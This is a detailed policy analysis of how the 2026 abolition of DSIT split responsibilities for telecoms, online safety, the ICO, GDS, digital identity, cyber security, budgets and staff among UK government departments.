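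Work on broadband has continued. On 22 September, *DCMS publishes Project Gigabit report from January 2026* (Ferguson, 2026) reported that DCMS had released a progress report eight months late, though DSIT was responsible for most of the delay. Six days later, *Govt boosts Openreach's UK Project Gigabit broadband framework to £2.346bn* (Jackson, 2026) reported a proposal to spend significantly more through Openreach, BT's network company. Smaller independent providers were worried at first. Their trade body warned the government about the effects of its new policy on broadband delivery and network resilience, according to Computer Weekly's *UK broadband altnets call for telecoms to be at heart of growth* (2026).

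DCMS also makes mobile policy, while Ofcom licenses the radio spectrum that networks use. The housing ministry controls the planning rules for masts, as it did before July. DCMS was working on the switch-off of 2G networks by 24 August, when one of its deputy directors wrote to techUK's members about how to prepare (Creek (2026), in *2G Switch-Off*).

The switch-off could endanger people whose personal alarms rely on old networks. On 15 July the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked DSIT how many devices and vulnerable people it would affect, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Chair to Secretary of State for Science and Technology* (2026). The MPs cited two deaths in 2023 after such alarms failed. They asked for answers to this and several other questions by 21 August, but DSIT closed within a week of the letter. Nandy and Jonathan Reynolds sent a joint reply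 on 9 September, almost three weeks late.

### Data protection and the ICO

The ICO enforces data protection and freedom of information law. Its sponsoring department oversees how it is run and answers for it in Parliament. The ICO's *Relationship with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* records that DSIT took over this role from the culture department in February 2023.

Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed* reported that in July 2026 nobody outside government knew who would next sponsor the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). The uncertainty came at a bad time, because an independent investigation had upheld several allegations about the workplace conduct of John Edwards, the former Information Commissioner, who had resigned. Liz Kendall had then promised an independent review of the ICO's culture, accountability and governance.

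On 29 July the government confirmed that DCMS had taken over the review but said Nandy was still considering advice on what to do next, according to *Review of UK data protection regulator handed to govt's culture department* (Figueiredo, 2026). This left some doubt about whether the review would happen until Nandy and Reynolds (2026) confirmed in a joint letter of 9 September that it would go ahead and that DCMS now sponsors the ICO. They expected to name the reviewer and publish a timetable early in the autumn, but it is unconfirmed whether they have done so.

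Ministers therefore took seven weeks to explain the ICO's position to the committee. The government had also waited five weeks to announce the ICO's new sponsor after Sunak created DSIT in February 2023, according to Hansard (2023).

DCMS sponsors the ICO and has probably also taken over data protection law, since it says it ensures that "data is used responsibly", but no government statement assigns that policy by name. BIST probably has Smart Data, which lets customers share their data with other companies, because *Baroness Lloyd of Effra CBE* lists it among her duties outside DCMS. It is also unconfirmed who took over DSIT's part in the *Memorandum of Understanding (MOU) between the Information Commissioner's Office and HM Government* (2026). Under that agreement, DSIT and the Cabinet Office led the government's work with the ICO to protect people's information.

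### The junior ministers

Ian Murray is the minister for online safety. *The Rt Hon Ian Murray MP* lists two jobs he held until July: creative industries, media and arts at the culture department (DCMS), and digital government and data at DSIT. By 16 November his title was Minister for Creative Industries, Media and Online Safety. He took over online safety from Kanishka Narayan and gave up the arts. *Baroness Mackenzie of Sherwood CBE*, the official biography of another DCMS minister, now lists the arts among her duties.

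Murray is probably also the minister for digital infrastructure. Mobile UK (2026), the mobile operators' trade body, welcomed him as telecoms minister on 17 August, but his official title does not include telecoms. Baroness Lloyd was responsible for telecoms at DSIT, according to *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State (Minister for Digital Economy)*. She is still responsible for spectrum and also speaks for DCMS on online safety in the Lords.

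DCMS probably settled these portfolios between 9 September, when Nandy and Reynolds still used Murray's old title, and 16 November, when Murray used his new one in Parliament. The Museums Association's *Ruth Mackenzie takes over museums brief at DCMS* (2026) noted on 27 August that the department had not fully confirmed them. The date on which DCMS published them is unconfirmed.

| Work | Home before July 2026 | Home in December 2026 | Minister | Basis |
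|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online safety | DSIT | DCMS | Ian Murray | Government statements: *Machinery of Government changes* and Murray's title |
| Misinformation and disinformation | DSIT, with the Home Office and Foreign Office | DCMS, with the Home Office and Foreign Office | Probably Murray | Government statement for DCMS; inference for the minister |
| Broadband, including the former Building Digital UK | DSIT | DCMS | Probably Murray | Government statement for telecoms; press report for the programmes; inference for the minister |
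| Mobile networks | DSIT | DCMS | Probably Murray | Government statement for the home; trade body for the minister |
| Spectrum policy | DSIT | DCMS | Baroness Lloyd | Government statement: Lloyd's biography |
| Sponsorship of the ICO | DSIT | DCMS | Lisa Nandy; junior minister unconfirmed | Government statement: letter from Nandy and Reynolds |
| Data protection policy | DSIT | Probably DCMS | Unconfirmed | Inference |

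If Murray is responsible for telecoms, he has a very large job. The government also has to renew the BBC's charter, which The Record lists among the politically sensitive work at DCMS. But he already knows the department and parts of DSIT's old work.

### Children's safety and online advertising

The plan to ban social media for under-16s remained in place after the move. On 1 July Kendall told MPs that 14,000 children and young people had responded to the consultation, according to Westminster Brief. She also hoped to announce further measures, including breaks in infinite scrolling, the design that keeps loading new posts. In November Murray described raising the age for social media as continuing work. Neither the ban's start date nor the scrolling measures are confirmed.

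Cheshire told MPs that Ofcom would need more resources to enforce the ban and was asking for them. He expected change to come gradually. More than 80% of children aged 11 to 16 already use social media, although the usual minimum age is 13.

Another DSIT project kept almost exactly to its timetable despite the break-up, because DCMS officials had worked on it with the Home Office. In June the government had given technology companies three months to show how they would stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images on phones and tablets. Nandy reported back on 8 September. Apple and Google had made significant commitments, but she said in *Lisa Nandy's statement on protecting children online* that these did not "meet the scale of this crisis". She promised a law requiring major technology platforms to build protections into devices, which she will reconsider if companies solve the problem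 first. She said the government would also make apps that children use block nudity.

Ministers and the advertising industry set up the Online Advertising Taskforce in 2023 to reduce harmful advertising without new laws. By July 2026 the science committee was disappointed that Kendall could not point to any action the taskforce had taken to stop advertising money from rewarding harmful but legal content. According to Beyond the Vote, the committee wrote in its letter that the taskforce had last met in November 2025, but it had met again on 2 July, with Murray in the chair (Online Advertising Taskforce, 2026). That was only its eighth meeting, although it was supposed to meet every quarter.

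The move could help here, because the taskforce had depended on officials in two departments. Nandy and Reynolds told the committee that these teams could now work together more effectively within DCMS. But they said the taskforce was concentrating on fraud, for which the Home Office is also responsible. On 1 December the Home Office and the Treasury backed Ofcom's proposals for stricter checks on advertisers, according to Business Quarter's *Technology platforms face renewed fraud scrutiny* (2026). It is unconfirmed whether the taskforce has acted since July on the content that worried the committee.

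### A harmful chatbot used by children

Suppose a 13-year-old spends hours talking to an AI chatbot that encourages self-harm and stores the conversations. Ofcom would first have to decide whether the Online Safety Act covers the service. As originally passed, the Act covers chatbots that search the web or let users share what they generate with others. Ofcom could investigate the Grok chatbot for creating fake nude images because Grok was part of X, a social network. A chatbot that only talks privately with one user could fall outside the Act. Starmer's government promised in February 2026 to close this gap for illegal content, but it is unconfirmed whether the change is in force.

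If the Online Safety Act applies, Ofcom can examine the company's risk assessment and age checks, fine it, and ask a court to restrict the service. Even if the Act does not apply, the ICO can separately investigate whether the company had a lawful reason to collect the child's data and protected it properly. AISI could test the underlying model if the company agreed, but it does not investigate complaints from the public. None of these roles changed in July.

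The responsible ministers did change. At DSIT, Narayan was responsible for both AISI and online safety as *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State (Minister for AI and Online Safety)*, and Kendall was in charge of data protection as well. Now Murray answers to MPs for online safety, Nandy's department oversees the ICO, and Narayan, who is at the Cabinet Office, answers for AI. The split matters more when the law needs changing than in a single case, because a parent who complains to the wrong minister should still reach the right regulator.

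If ministers wanted to extend the Online Safety Act to every chatbot, DCMS would lead, but Narayan would want a say because the rule would affect AI companies and perhaps the government's own chatbots. If they wanted to make developers test models for harm to children before release, Narayan would probably lead, but would need DCMS's help to make the tests consistent with Ofcom's codes. Kendall could have settled either question within DSIT. Nandy may be more willing to impose strict rules, since she is not responsible for AI's growth, but she cannot make AI policy alone. If she and Narayan disagree, Burnham's new cabinet committee on AI will have to decide.

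## Who is now responsible for digital government, digital identity and cyber security

DCMS also took over digital identity policy, cyber security policy and the Government Digital Service (GDS). GDS's work is quite unlike the rest of the department's. Its engineers and designers build online services, and it tries to get other departments to build better ones, while officials in online safety and telecoms mostly write rules for companies. The main exception to DCMS's responsibility for these areas is AI in the public sector, which the Cabinet Office leads even though many of the engineers are in GDS.

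### What GDS does

GDS runs GOV.UK, the government's main website since 2012. It builds shared tools so that each department doesn't have to make its own. One Login signs people in to services, Notify sends text messages for public bodies, and another GDS system sends emergency alerts to mobile phones. GDS also sets standards for online services across government.

Organisations other than GDS run most online public services. The tax authority handles tax returns and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) handles benefit claims, each with its own staff and often on old systems. The public sector spends over £26 billion a year on digital technology, according to DSIT's *State of digital government review* (2025). GDS's spending is about 1.5% of that, so it depends heavily on persuading other organisations to spend their money differently.

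### The first move, from the Cabinet Office to DSIT

The Government Digital Service (GDS) began in the Cabinet Office in 2011. By 2024 the Cabinet Office also had the Central Digital and Data Office, which handled digital strategy across government, and the Incubator for AI (i.AI). Laura Gilbert, who had run i.AI, told MPs that it was "technically based in Cabinet Office" but reported to No. 10, according to a parliamentary transcript.

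In July 2024 Keir Starmer moved all three teams to DSIT, which he wanted to be the "digital centre of government". He told MPs that one department would then both deliver digital services and promote innovation in the public and private sectors. By January 2025 DSIT had merged the three teams under the GDS name. It also added the Geospatial Commission, which worked on location data, and part of a unit for responsible technology, according to a ministerial statement on the UK Parliament website. The transfer of 1,226 staff took until summer 2025.

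The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee blamed this move for some of the delays in digital government, but it also found problems that the move did not explain. Its report *Rewiring the state* (2026), published seven weeks before the break-up, said the government had a vision for digital services but no clear plan for achieving it. The government's roadmap had no overall measures of success. The committee also thought that, by talking of saving £45 billion a year through digitisation, ministers had damaged their own credibility and demoralised civil servants. Emily Middleton, one of the two directors general who lead GDS, told the committee that there was "serious fragmentation" in digital spending.

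Emran Mian, DSIT's permanent secretary, gave a more favourable account in Civil Service World's *'Not just a policy department'*, an interview from the months before the break-up. He accepted that the merger had not gone "100% smoothly", but said GDS had turned DSIT into a department that "builds things". He also said DSIT had four years of funding for digital work, including £1.2 billion for priorities shared across government. Christine Bellamy, the other director general at GDS, said GDS could build the digital driving licence but would never have got it "across the line" without DSIT's policy staff.

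Mian and Bellamy were defending their own department, but their account is mostly compatible with the MPs' account. They described how well teams worked together inside DSIT, while the MPs were more concerned with what had changed in the rest of government. Bellamy also said that the merger was essentially complete after a year. If she was right, DSIT had only a few months to benefit from it before Burnham moved GDS again.

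### AI in public services

The Cabinet Office leads on AI, while DCMS is responsible for modernising public services through GDS. These roles are hard to separate because much of the modernising now involves AI.

The management chart that DCMS (2026) gave to MPs in September shows the overlap. The Government Chief AI Officer is in GDS, under Middleton, and so works for a department that does not lead on AI in government. The chart is interim and does not list i.AI by name, so the best evidence for where i.AI now belongs is Heloise Dunlop's statement, for the Institute for Government, that it is part of GDS.

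i.AI had begun to narrow its work before the break-up. In April 2026 DSIT told MPs that it was closing some pilots because newer commercial products had overtaken them. Civil Service World named three that had ended, including Minute, which transcribed and summarised meetings. The Ministry of Justice had already adapted Minute for probation officers and halved the time staff there spent on notes. DSIT chose to concentrate on Extract, the planning tool, and Consult, which analyses responses to public consultations. This makes the division with the Cabinet Office a little easier, since the Cabinet Office can encourage officials to use commercial AI tools without i.AI's engineers.

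A service for the public, such as GOV.UK Chat, is more complicated. This AI assistant helps people find their way around government services. Its trials had finished by January 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026), and DSIT later launched it in the GOV.UK app. Suppose ministers now want it to explain to claimants why their benefit payments have changed. This would be a plausible next step because GDS was already working with DWP on showing benefit updates in the app.

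As with Extract, the Cabinet Office could make the project a priority, but Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, would decide whether GDS's engineers worked on it. The work and pensions secretary would decide whether the assistant could use claimants' records, and would have to answer for any wrong advice about benefits. The Cabinet Office would lead on the policy, but either of the other two departments could stop the project.

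If GDS had to buy the AI model from a company, it could face an older dispute over who manages technology suppliers. GDS has a small team of digital buying experts, but the main commercial function, with about 6,000 staff, was in the Cabinet Office. MPs had complained that earlier reorganisations left it unclear who was responsible for improving how the government buys technology, according to Civil Service World's *Government 'lacks capability' to address longstanding digital procurement issues*. They asked DSIT and the Cabinet Office which of them led on suppliers, as Civil Service World's *MPs 'must wait' for answers to concerns about departments' tech procurement* reported. The July fact sheet does not answer this question, which DCMS has now inherited.

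### Digital identity

Burnham cancelled the plan for a national digital ID, which Starmer had announced in September 2025. People would have needed the ID to prove their right to work. Burnham did not cancel the separate plans for One Login and the GOV.UK Wallet, which GDS already runs. The wallet is a phone app feature that holds official documents such as the veterans' card.

DSIT was at first responsible for both the policy and the technology of digital identity. In October 2025 Starmer put the Cabinet Office in charge of the national scheme's policy, legislation and overall direction, and left DSIT to design and build it. GDS kept One Login and the Wallet, but some DSIT policy staff were expected to move, according to Computer Weekly. Ian Murray, then a DSIT minister, defended the split to MPs by saying that GDS often built services for other departments, according to a UK Parliament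 transcript. GDS did often do this, but the national ID was a harder case because ministers had not decided what it was for. By January 2026 they had dropped the plan to make it compulsory. In June the science committee still found its design, cost and scope uncertain. The Cabinet Office was then recruiting business and civil society leaders to help, according to its *Business and civil society leaders brought together to help build digital ID* (2026).

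Burnham had opposed the digital ID scheme from the start. On 18 July, two days before he took office, a spokesperson said he would scrap it, according to Reuters' *Next UK prime minister Andy Burnham drops digital ID scheme* (2026). The officials working on the scheme had not been told. Cat Little, the Cabinet Office's permanent secretary, apologised to them on 21 July and said the remaining work would go to DCMS, according to PoliticsHome's *Confusion In Whitehall Over Burnham Plan To Scrap Digital ID* (2026).

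This left it unclear what Burnham had cancelled. His spokesperson pointed to the consultation on the policy and the preparations in other departments. Insiders told PoliticsHome that the government had spent around £15 million. But the technical work had not started, according to the Institute for Government, so no working system closed.

The savings are also uncertain. Burnham said they would help pay for a cut in VAT on household energy bills, which the Treasury expected to cost £850 million in the first year. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster, had estimated that digital ID could cost £1.8 billion over three years, though Mian told MPs that the government did not recognise that figure. The scheme had no dedicated funding and departments were going to pay for it from their existing budgets, so Helen Miller of the Institute for Fiscal Studies concluded that the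 government would still have to find about £850 million of cuts elsewhere.

One Login, the Wallet and the GOV.UK app all continue. *Making the government's first digital wallet a reality* (Government Digital Service, 2026) says the next major addition to the Wallet is the digital driving licence, which GDS is working on with the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency. DSIT had planned to launch the licence in 2026, but whether it is available yet is unconfirmed.

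The July changes put identity policy and the people who build the technology back in one department after nine months apart, though in separate groups. In the September chart, One Login is in GDS under Bellamy, while digital identity policy is in Digital Foundations under Sarah Connolly. Both directors general report to Storey, the permanent secretary. The move should help with the driving licence, but it came too late for the national ID, which had most needed the two teams to work together.

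DSIT was responsible for the rules for private companies that check people's identities, and DCMS has probably taken these over too. Some of these companies were so worried about the national scheme that they held what Computer Weekly's *UK government backtracks on plans for mandatory digital ID* called a "showdown meeting" with the minister in charge. Scrapping the scheme should reassure them. But DCMS, like DSIT before it, would be overseeing this market while running a government wallet that could compete with some of their products.

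### Cyber security

The fact sheet does not mention cyber security. Computer Weekly's *Will digital government recover from DSIT breakup?* reports that responsibility for it would go to DCMS, citing an internal document that DSIT confirmed. The responsibility includes protecting the government's own computer systems and making cyber security policy for the rest of the economy.

When Starmer moved responsibility for the government's own cyber security to DSIT in June 2025, he wanted GDS to combine that work with its own technical expertise. DCMS's September chart instead shows the Government Cyber Unit outside GDS, in Connolly's group, next to the team for cyber security in the wider economy. Whether the unit left GDS before or after July is unconfirmed. GDS still has a team for the security of its own products.

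A reasonable argument for this arrangement is that the same director general can now compare what the government requires of hospitals and water companies with what it does itself. But the unit is further from the engineers Starmer had wanted it to work with, and it does not run other departments' defences. Each department protects its own systems, with technical help from the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Responsibility was already divided before the break-up. The two ministers at MPs' hearing on government data breaches represented four departments, according to a UK Parliament transcript.

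Old computer systems are one of the largest problems. The Science and Technology Committee found that outdated and insecure systems were common across the public sector and put people's data increasingly at risk. The government has promised an action plan by the end of 2026 for a taskforce to modernise them, according to the committee's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026). The government refused to say which departments had not yet adopted basic precautions with data.

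For the wider economy, the main task is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which DSIT wrote and DCMS inherited. Baroness Lloyd, whose title includes "Cyber", is probably responsible for it. The law firm Pinsent Masons suggested that the changes in government could delay the bill, according to SC Media UK's *How The UK's Recent Cabinet Changes Could Impact Cybersecurity*. The bill had not become law by the end of November, when ministers were still planning an amendment. It is unclear whether the move to DCMS slowed it.

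The bill also gives DCMS a conflict of interest. DCMS would probably carry out the planned review of whether the new rules should cover the government's own services, and its Government Cyber Unit would have to help departments meet any new requirements. DCMS knows the subject best, but it has a reason to avoid rules that departments would fail to meet.

Companies in the industry disagreed about the move. Grace Carter of the software company Elastic told SC Media UK that the department taking over cyber security did not have it in its name or main purpose. Yogesh Agarwal of RightCue was more worried about separating it from AI, because AI systems create new ways to attack computers and need protection themselves. Jake Taylor of Filigran saw some logic in keeping it with GDS and telecoms. Agarwal's objection is probably the strongest, since AISI studies how AI can help attackers and is now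 in a different department from the officials who write cyber security rules. The two can still share findings, as AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre had to do before July.

### The head of the digital profession

Susannah Storey, DCMS's permanent secretary, replaced Mian as head of the government's digital and data profession, according to *DCMS perm sec Susannah Storey becomes head of digital and data profession* (Markson, 2026). The profession includes the engineers, data specialists and designers in every department. Its head represents them among the most senior officials and works on matters such as training and pay, but does not manage them day to day.

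Storey knows the subject well. She ran digital and media policy at the culture department from 2019 to 2023, worked briefly at the new DSIT, and returned to the culture department as permanent secretary in June 2023. Like Mian, she has a policy background. Mian said he led the profession together with directors general from DSIT and the large operational departments, some of whom knew the technology better than he did. Whether Storey has kept that arrangement is unconfirmed.

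Starmer's government had decided not to replace the last chief digital officer. In June 2026 the science committee asked for a new one at permanent secretary level. The government did not address this recommendation in its October reply, according to the Science and Technology Committee. Storey is a permanent secretary, as the MPs wanted, but she also runs a department responsible for museums, sport, broadcasting and online safety. Below her, Bellamy and Middleton were still in interim jobs at GDS in August.

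| Work | Home before July 2026 | Home in December 2026 | Minister | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDS, including One Login and the GOV.UK Wallet | DSIT | DCMS | Lisa Nandy; junior minister unconfirmed | Government statement: *Machinery of Government changes* |
| i.AI | DSIT, in GDS | DCMS, in GDS | Nandy; junior minister unconfirmed | Think tank comment: Dunlop |
| Digital identity policy | Cabinet Office | DCMS | Nandy; junior minister unconfirmed | Government statement: *Machinery of Government changes* |
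| Rules for private identity companies | DSIT | Probably DCMS | Unconfirmed | Inference |
| Cyber security of government systems | DSIT | DCMS | Probably Baroness Lloyd | Government statement for the home: DCMS; inference for the minister |
| Cyber security in the wider economy | DSIT | DCMS | Probably Lloyd | Government statement for the home: DCMS; inference for the minister |
| Leadership of the digital profession | Emran Mian, DSIT | Susannah Storey, DCMS | Not a ministerial post | Press report: Markson |

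Murray was the minister for digital government at DSIT, but his current title does not mention digital government. He may still be responsible for it, or Nandy may have given it to someone else.

### Whether a culture department has enough authority

Critics who think DCMS is too weak to house GDS point to GDS's early success in the Cabinet Office, where the minister, Francis Maude, backed it strongly and it could block some technology spending by other departments.

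But GDS lost much of that influence without leaving the Cabinet Office. Maude stepped down in 2015, and several senior people left GDS. In 2019 a committee of MPs found that it had "lost its way" and lacked the authority to encourage change, according to UKAuthority's *MPs call for shake up in digital government*. The MPs mainly blamed a lack of political leadership after Maude, according to Computer Weekly. Global Government Forum's *UK's digital strategy has lost momentum, say MPs* reported that Britain had fallen from first to fourth in a United Nations survey of online government between 2016 and 2018, but the ranking is weak evidence, since other countries may have improved faster.

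This suggests that a determined minister matters more than the choice of department. But the same minister would have more power in the Cabinet Office than in DCMS. If a large department refuses to replace an old system or adopt One Login, Nandy can argue with its secretary of state but cannot cut its budget. She would need help from the Treasury or Burnham. Before 2024, a minister for the Cabinet Office would have needed that help too, but was better placed to get it.

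GDS may manage well enough where it has something useful to offer. Departments have reasons to use One Login and Notify, which save them the cost of building their own, and half a million people had the GOV.UK app by the time of Mian's interview. GDS will probably find it harder to make departments spend money or give up control. *The Scaling State*, published in October by the think tank Re:State, traces the government's weak digital results partly to how it handles funding, procurement and accountability. DCMS cannot change most of the rules on these by itself.

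Burnham's response to the November attack on DWP also supports the critics. He put the cabinet secretary in charge of checking departments' defences, although the Government Cyber Unit is in DCMS. The unit may well do much of the work, but other departments were more likely to take a request seriously if it came from the cabinet secretary than from DCMS.

Nandy also lacks basic information about what other departments spend on digital transformation. In October the government told MPs that it could not publish annual figures for this spending because its financial systems could not produce them. It promised only to consider improvements "over time". Chi Onwurah, the committee's chair, said the abolition of DSIT had added to concerns about who was responsible for digital change, and asked the government to reconsider its reply.

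## Moving the legal powers, budgets and staff

DSIT's officials had new ministers within a day or two of Burnham taking office, but moving their budgets, contracts, pay and computers takes longer. Most legal powers can move immediately, but a few need an order. Budgets usually move near the end of the financial year, and differences in pay and IT can last for years.

### Powers that move immediately

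Most Acts of Parliament give powers to "the Secretary of State" without saying which one. In law there is only one office of Secretary of State, but more than a dozen ministers hold it at the same time, and any of them can use its powers. The prime minister decides which minister uses them for each subject. Civil servants call this "entrustment", and it needs no legislation.

Much of DSIT's work changed hands this way in July. DCMS's *Senior Management Structure (Interim)* (2026), which the department gave to MPs in September, lists Ofcom and the data protection regulator, the ICO, as responsibilities that moved from DSIT in July. The list already uses the ICO's new name, the Information Commission.

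Entrustment does not work for every power, as the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Secretaries of State for Energy Security* (2023) explains. Some laws give powers to a particular named secretary of state, and another cannot use them until the law is changed. A minister who is not a secretary of state also cannot use powers that belong to one. That was a problem in 2023, when Sunak gave decisions on foreign takeovers to the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a Cabinet Office minister.

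Most secretaries of state are "corporations sole", so the law treats the office as a legal person, separate from the politician who holds it. The office can own buildings, sign contracts and owe money, and its property, contracts and debts stay with it when the minister leaves. If a company signed a contract with DSIT before July, its contract is probably with the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology. Burnham could give the work to Lisa Nandy or Jonathan Reynolds at once, but the contract does not automatically move with it.

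### The orders of 2016 and 2023

A transfer of functions order deals with these cases. The monarch makes it under the Ministers of the Crown Act 1975, on the formal advice of the Privy Council, a body of senior politicians and others. Parliament did not have to approve the last two major orders in advance. The government laid each one before Parliament about a week after the monarch made it, and it came into force about three weeks later.

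The order *The Secretaries of State for Energy Security and Net Zero* (2023) gave DSIT its legal existence. It made the department's secretary of state a corporation sole and transferred the powers that earlier laws had given by name to the business and culture secretaries. It also transferred property, rights and liabilities, including those for work that had already moved by entrustment. A schedule made 82 sets of amendments to other laws, ranging from the Imperial War Museum Act 1920 to European rules on the labelling of spirits. The government did not consult, because the order only gave legal effect to a decision Sunak had already announced. It also did not carry out a full impact assessment, because it expected no significant effect on businesses, charities or the public sector.

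Many of the amendments only replaced one department's name with another. The Public Records Act 1958, for example, names the department that the Met Office belongs to. The 2016 order changed that name from the Department for Business, Innovation and Skills to the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS), and the 2023 order changed it to DSIT. The next order will presumably change it to BIST. The 2023 order also removed "Digital" from the culture secretary's title in the 1920 museum law. Burnham put the word back in the title three years later.

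*The Secretaries of State for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy* (2016), the order that followed Theresa May's reorganisation of government, took longer. Before it was made, responsibility for education in prisons had already moved twice, from the business department to the education department and then to the justice department. The order then transferred the related property and liabilities to the justice secretary.

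Both orders also protect outsiders from the change. Under the 2016 order, legal proceedings against an old department continue against the new one, earlier decisions remain valid, and people can still use forms printed with the old name. Anyone who was suing DSIT in July 2026 can expect their case to continue against a successor department.

| Stage | 2016 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the changes | 13 July | 7 February | 21 July |
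| Monarch makes the order | 12 October | 4 April | Unconfirmed |
| Government lays it before Parliament | 19 October | 13 April | Unconfirmed |
| Order comes into force | 9 November | 3 May | Unconfirmed |
| Days from start to finish | 119 | 85 | 137 by 5 December, with no known order |

No order for the 2026 changes had been found by 5 December, although one may exist. If there is none, the government is now slower than it was in 2016 or 2023. Departments worked without an order for three or four months in both those years, so the delay is manageable, but it is inconvenient wherever a law names DSIT's secretary of state or a contract needs a clear owner.

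The 2023 memorandum shows roughly what a new order would have to cover. That year, DSIT gained powers over telecoms and data from the culture secretary, and over science, research and intellectual property from the business secretary. Most of these powers now have to go back.

Reynolds probably does not need an order to decide on foreign takeovers. The 2023 order let the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster use the powers in the National Security and Investment Act, but did not take them away from secretaries of state. The memorandum explained that these decisions resemble those of a court, so another senior minister might have to step in if the Chancellor had a conflict of interest. Reynolds could have a conflict if a foreign company tried to buy Quantum Motion, because BIST's British Business Bank has invested in it. Louise Haigh could then decide instead, as Chancellor of the Duchy of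 Lancaster.

### Why Reynolds has two titles

On 21 July Reynolds took his oath as Secretary of State for "Business Innovation, Science and Trade (Business and Trade)", according to the Privy Council (2026). The record gives no reason for the title in brackets, which was probably included because it was still the legal name of his office. The 2023 order had made that office a corporation sole, and announcing a new name in a press release does not amend the laws and contracts that use the old one.

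The old title lets Reynolds use powers that belong to the business secretary by name. One is a power under the Serious Organised Crime and Police Act 2005 to offer immunity from prosecution, which *The Secretaries of State for Energy Security and Net Zero* transferred to the Secretary of State for Business and Trade. He can also sign documents for the old department's contracts and property.

The brackets do not solve the same problem for DSIT because they leave out its secretary of state's title. It is unconfirmed whether any minister has legally held that office since Liz Kendall left, or who can use the few powers that name it. Lawyers can probably manage this for a few months, but it is a good reason not to delay the order much longer.

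### Budgets and accounting officers

Parliament approves money for each department separately, for purposes that the department sets out in its Estimate, so ministers cannot simply move DSIT's money into BIST's account. MPs normally approve the main Estimates by July and the revised ones, called Supplementary Estimates, in February or March. When functions move during the year, the Supplementary Estimates reduce the old department's budget and increase those of the departments that took over its work, normally without changing the total.

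DSIT had planned to spend £17.3 billion in 2026-27. If the government follows the usual timetable, most of that money will have been spent before Parliament approves the transfer. DSIT will therefore remain in the public finances for most of the year, even though it no longer has ministers. Grants can continue because the old Estimate normally funds the work until the new one takes effect.

The accounting officer for an Estimate also remains responsible for the money in it until the transfer. Emran Mian was DSIT's accounting officer. If he no longer is, the Treasury has to appoint someone else, such as the permanent secretary of one of the receiving departments. It is unconfirmed who has been responsible for DSIT's Estimate since July.

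An accounting officer has to object when a minister proposes spending that is improper or poor value for money. The minister can then go ahead only by giving a written instruction, which normally becomes public. The Sovereign AI Unit's accounting officer will eventually be at BIST, while the Cabinet Office decides AI strategy. If Narayan wanted the unit to make a risky investment, BIST's permanent secretary would have to defend it to MPs.

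The largest transfer will be to BIST. The National Audit Office's *Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade 2025-26* (2026) puts DSIT's spending for that year at £15.5 billion and the old business department's at £2.7 billion. Times Higher Education had put the business department's figure at £4 billion in July, so science will dominate BIST's budget even more than early coverage suggested.

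BIST also inherits the three main risks that auditors had identified in DSIT's accounts, all concerning UKRI: whether grants went to their intended purposes, the value of its pensions, and its move to a new accounting system. The merger did not cause these risks, but BIST has to oversee UKRI's new system while combining its own finances with part of DSIT's.

Comparing budgets before and after the move will be hard. Government accounts normally show a transferred function as if it had always belonged to its new department, with the previous year's figures revised to match. This makes BIST's figures for the two years comparable with each other, but not with the figures DSIT published. A small cut to research could easily go unnoticed among the transfers unless BIST explains each one.

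### How many people are moving

DSIT had 3,895 staff on its payroll in March 2026, and nearly all of them now work for a different department. The government has not published how many went to each department. In 2024, 1,226 people moved from the Cabinet Office to DSIT with GDS and its related teams, so nearly a third of DSIT's staff probably went to DCMS with GDS alone. The telecoms, online safety and cyber security teams would add to that share.

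The move also affects the staff of the old business department, which had an average of 7,531 full-time equivalent staff in 2025-26, about twice as many as DSIT. The National Audit Office expects BIST to publish audited staff numbers in its annual report in 2027.

For some teams this was the second move in a short time. Building Digital UK had been part of DSIT's core for less than nine months when it went to DCMS. Murray (2025) had presented its move into the core as part of DSIT's growth into a department of digital delivery. DSIT had handled preparations for severe space weather for only about seven months before they went to BIST.

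Mian lost his department and his role as head of the digital profession, which went to Susannah Storey, as Markson reported. It is unconfirmed whether he has another government post.

Prospect (2026), a trade union for specialists such as engineers and scientists, wanted the government to consult in detail on which teams would move and how the move would affect them. On 22 July it said it was seeking early commitments that nobody would lose job security or have worse employment terms. It is unconfirmed whether the government has made these commitments. Computer Weekly said the changes would probably lead to job losses in some teams, but gave no numbers.

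Any job losses are most likely in corporate services such as finance and personnel. In September DCMS still had two sets of these services, one from the old DCMS and one from DSIT. Andrew Pattison was chief operating officer and chief financial officer for the old DCMS services, and the post of chief operating officer for the DSIT services was vacant. DCMS had started to combine strategy, analysis, communications and legal advice, but not finance or personnel. It will not need two chief operating officers permanently, though it may need most of their staff while the transfer continues.

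### Pay, IT and buildings

Government departments set their own pay scales for staff below the senior grades, so after a merger two people can do similar jobs in the same team for different salaries. Leaving the difference alone is cheaper, but the lower-paid person will reasonably resent it. Raising the lower salary is fairer, but the department has to pay the extra every year.

IT causes more daily trouble. Until staff share a system, they may have different laptops, shared folders and ways of booking a room or approving an invoice. Ben Johnson, the former ministerial adviser, told Times Higher Education that DSIT's staff faced months of reorganisation as they got "new email addresses and desks". Earlier changes were also slow. In April 2023, about two months after BEIS closed, the official in charge of the transition at the new energy department still had a BEIS email address. The formal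 transfer of GDS's staff to DSIT took about a year, and DSIT's separate whistleblowing policies lasted even longer.

DSIT never fully separated from the energy department either. Because both had come out of BEIS, they shared a service for IT, buildings and personnel called Integrated Corporate Services. DCMS's September chart includes a team to manage that service. DCMS may therefore have to buy IT support for its new staff through a service shared with a department that was not involved in the July changes, or pay to move those staff off it.

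DSIT, DCMS and the old business department all belonged to Matrix, a programme to give several departments the same personnel and finance systems. If they already use the same software, moving someone's payroll record should be much easier than it was in 2023.

According to The National Archives' *Machinery of Government and organisational change*, public records keep their legal status when they move, and both the old and the new department must make sure that the information remains unchanged. This is fairly simple when a whole team moves with its files, but harder for AI policy, where one DSIT folder could contain papers that the Cabinet Office, BIST and DCMS all need.

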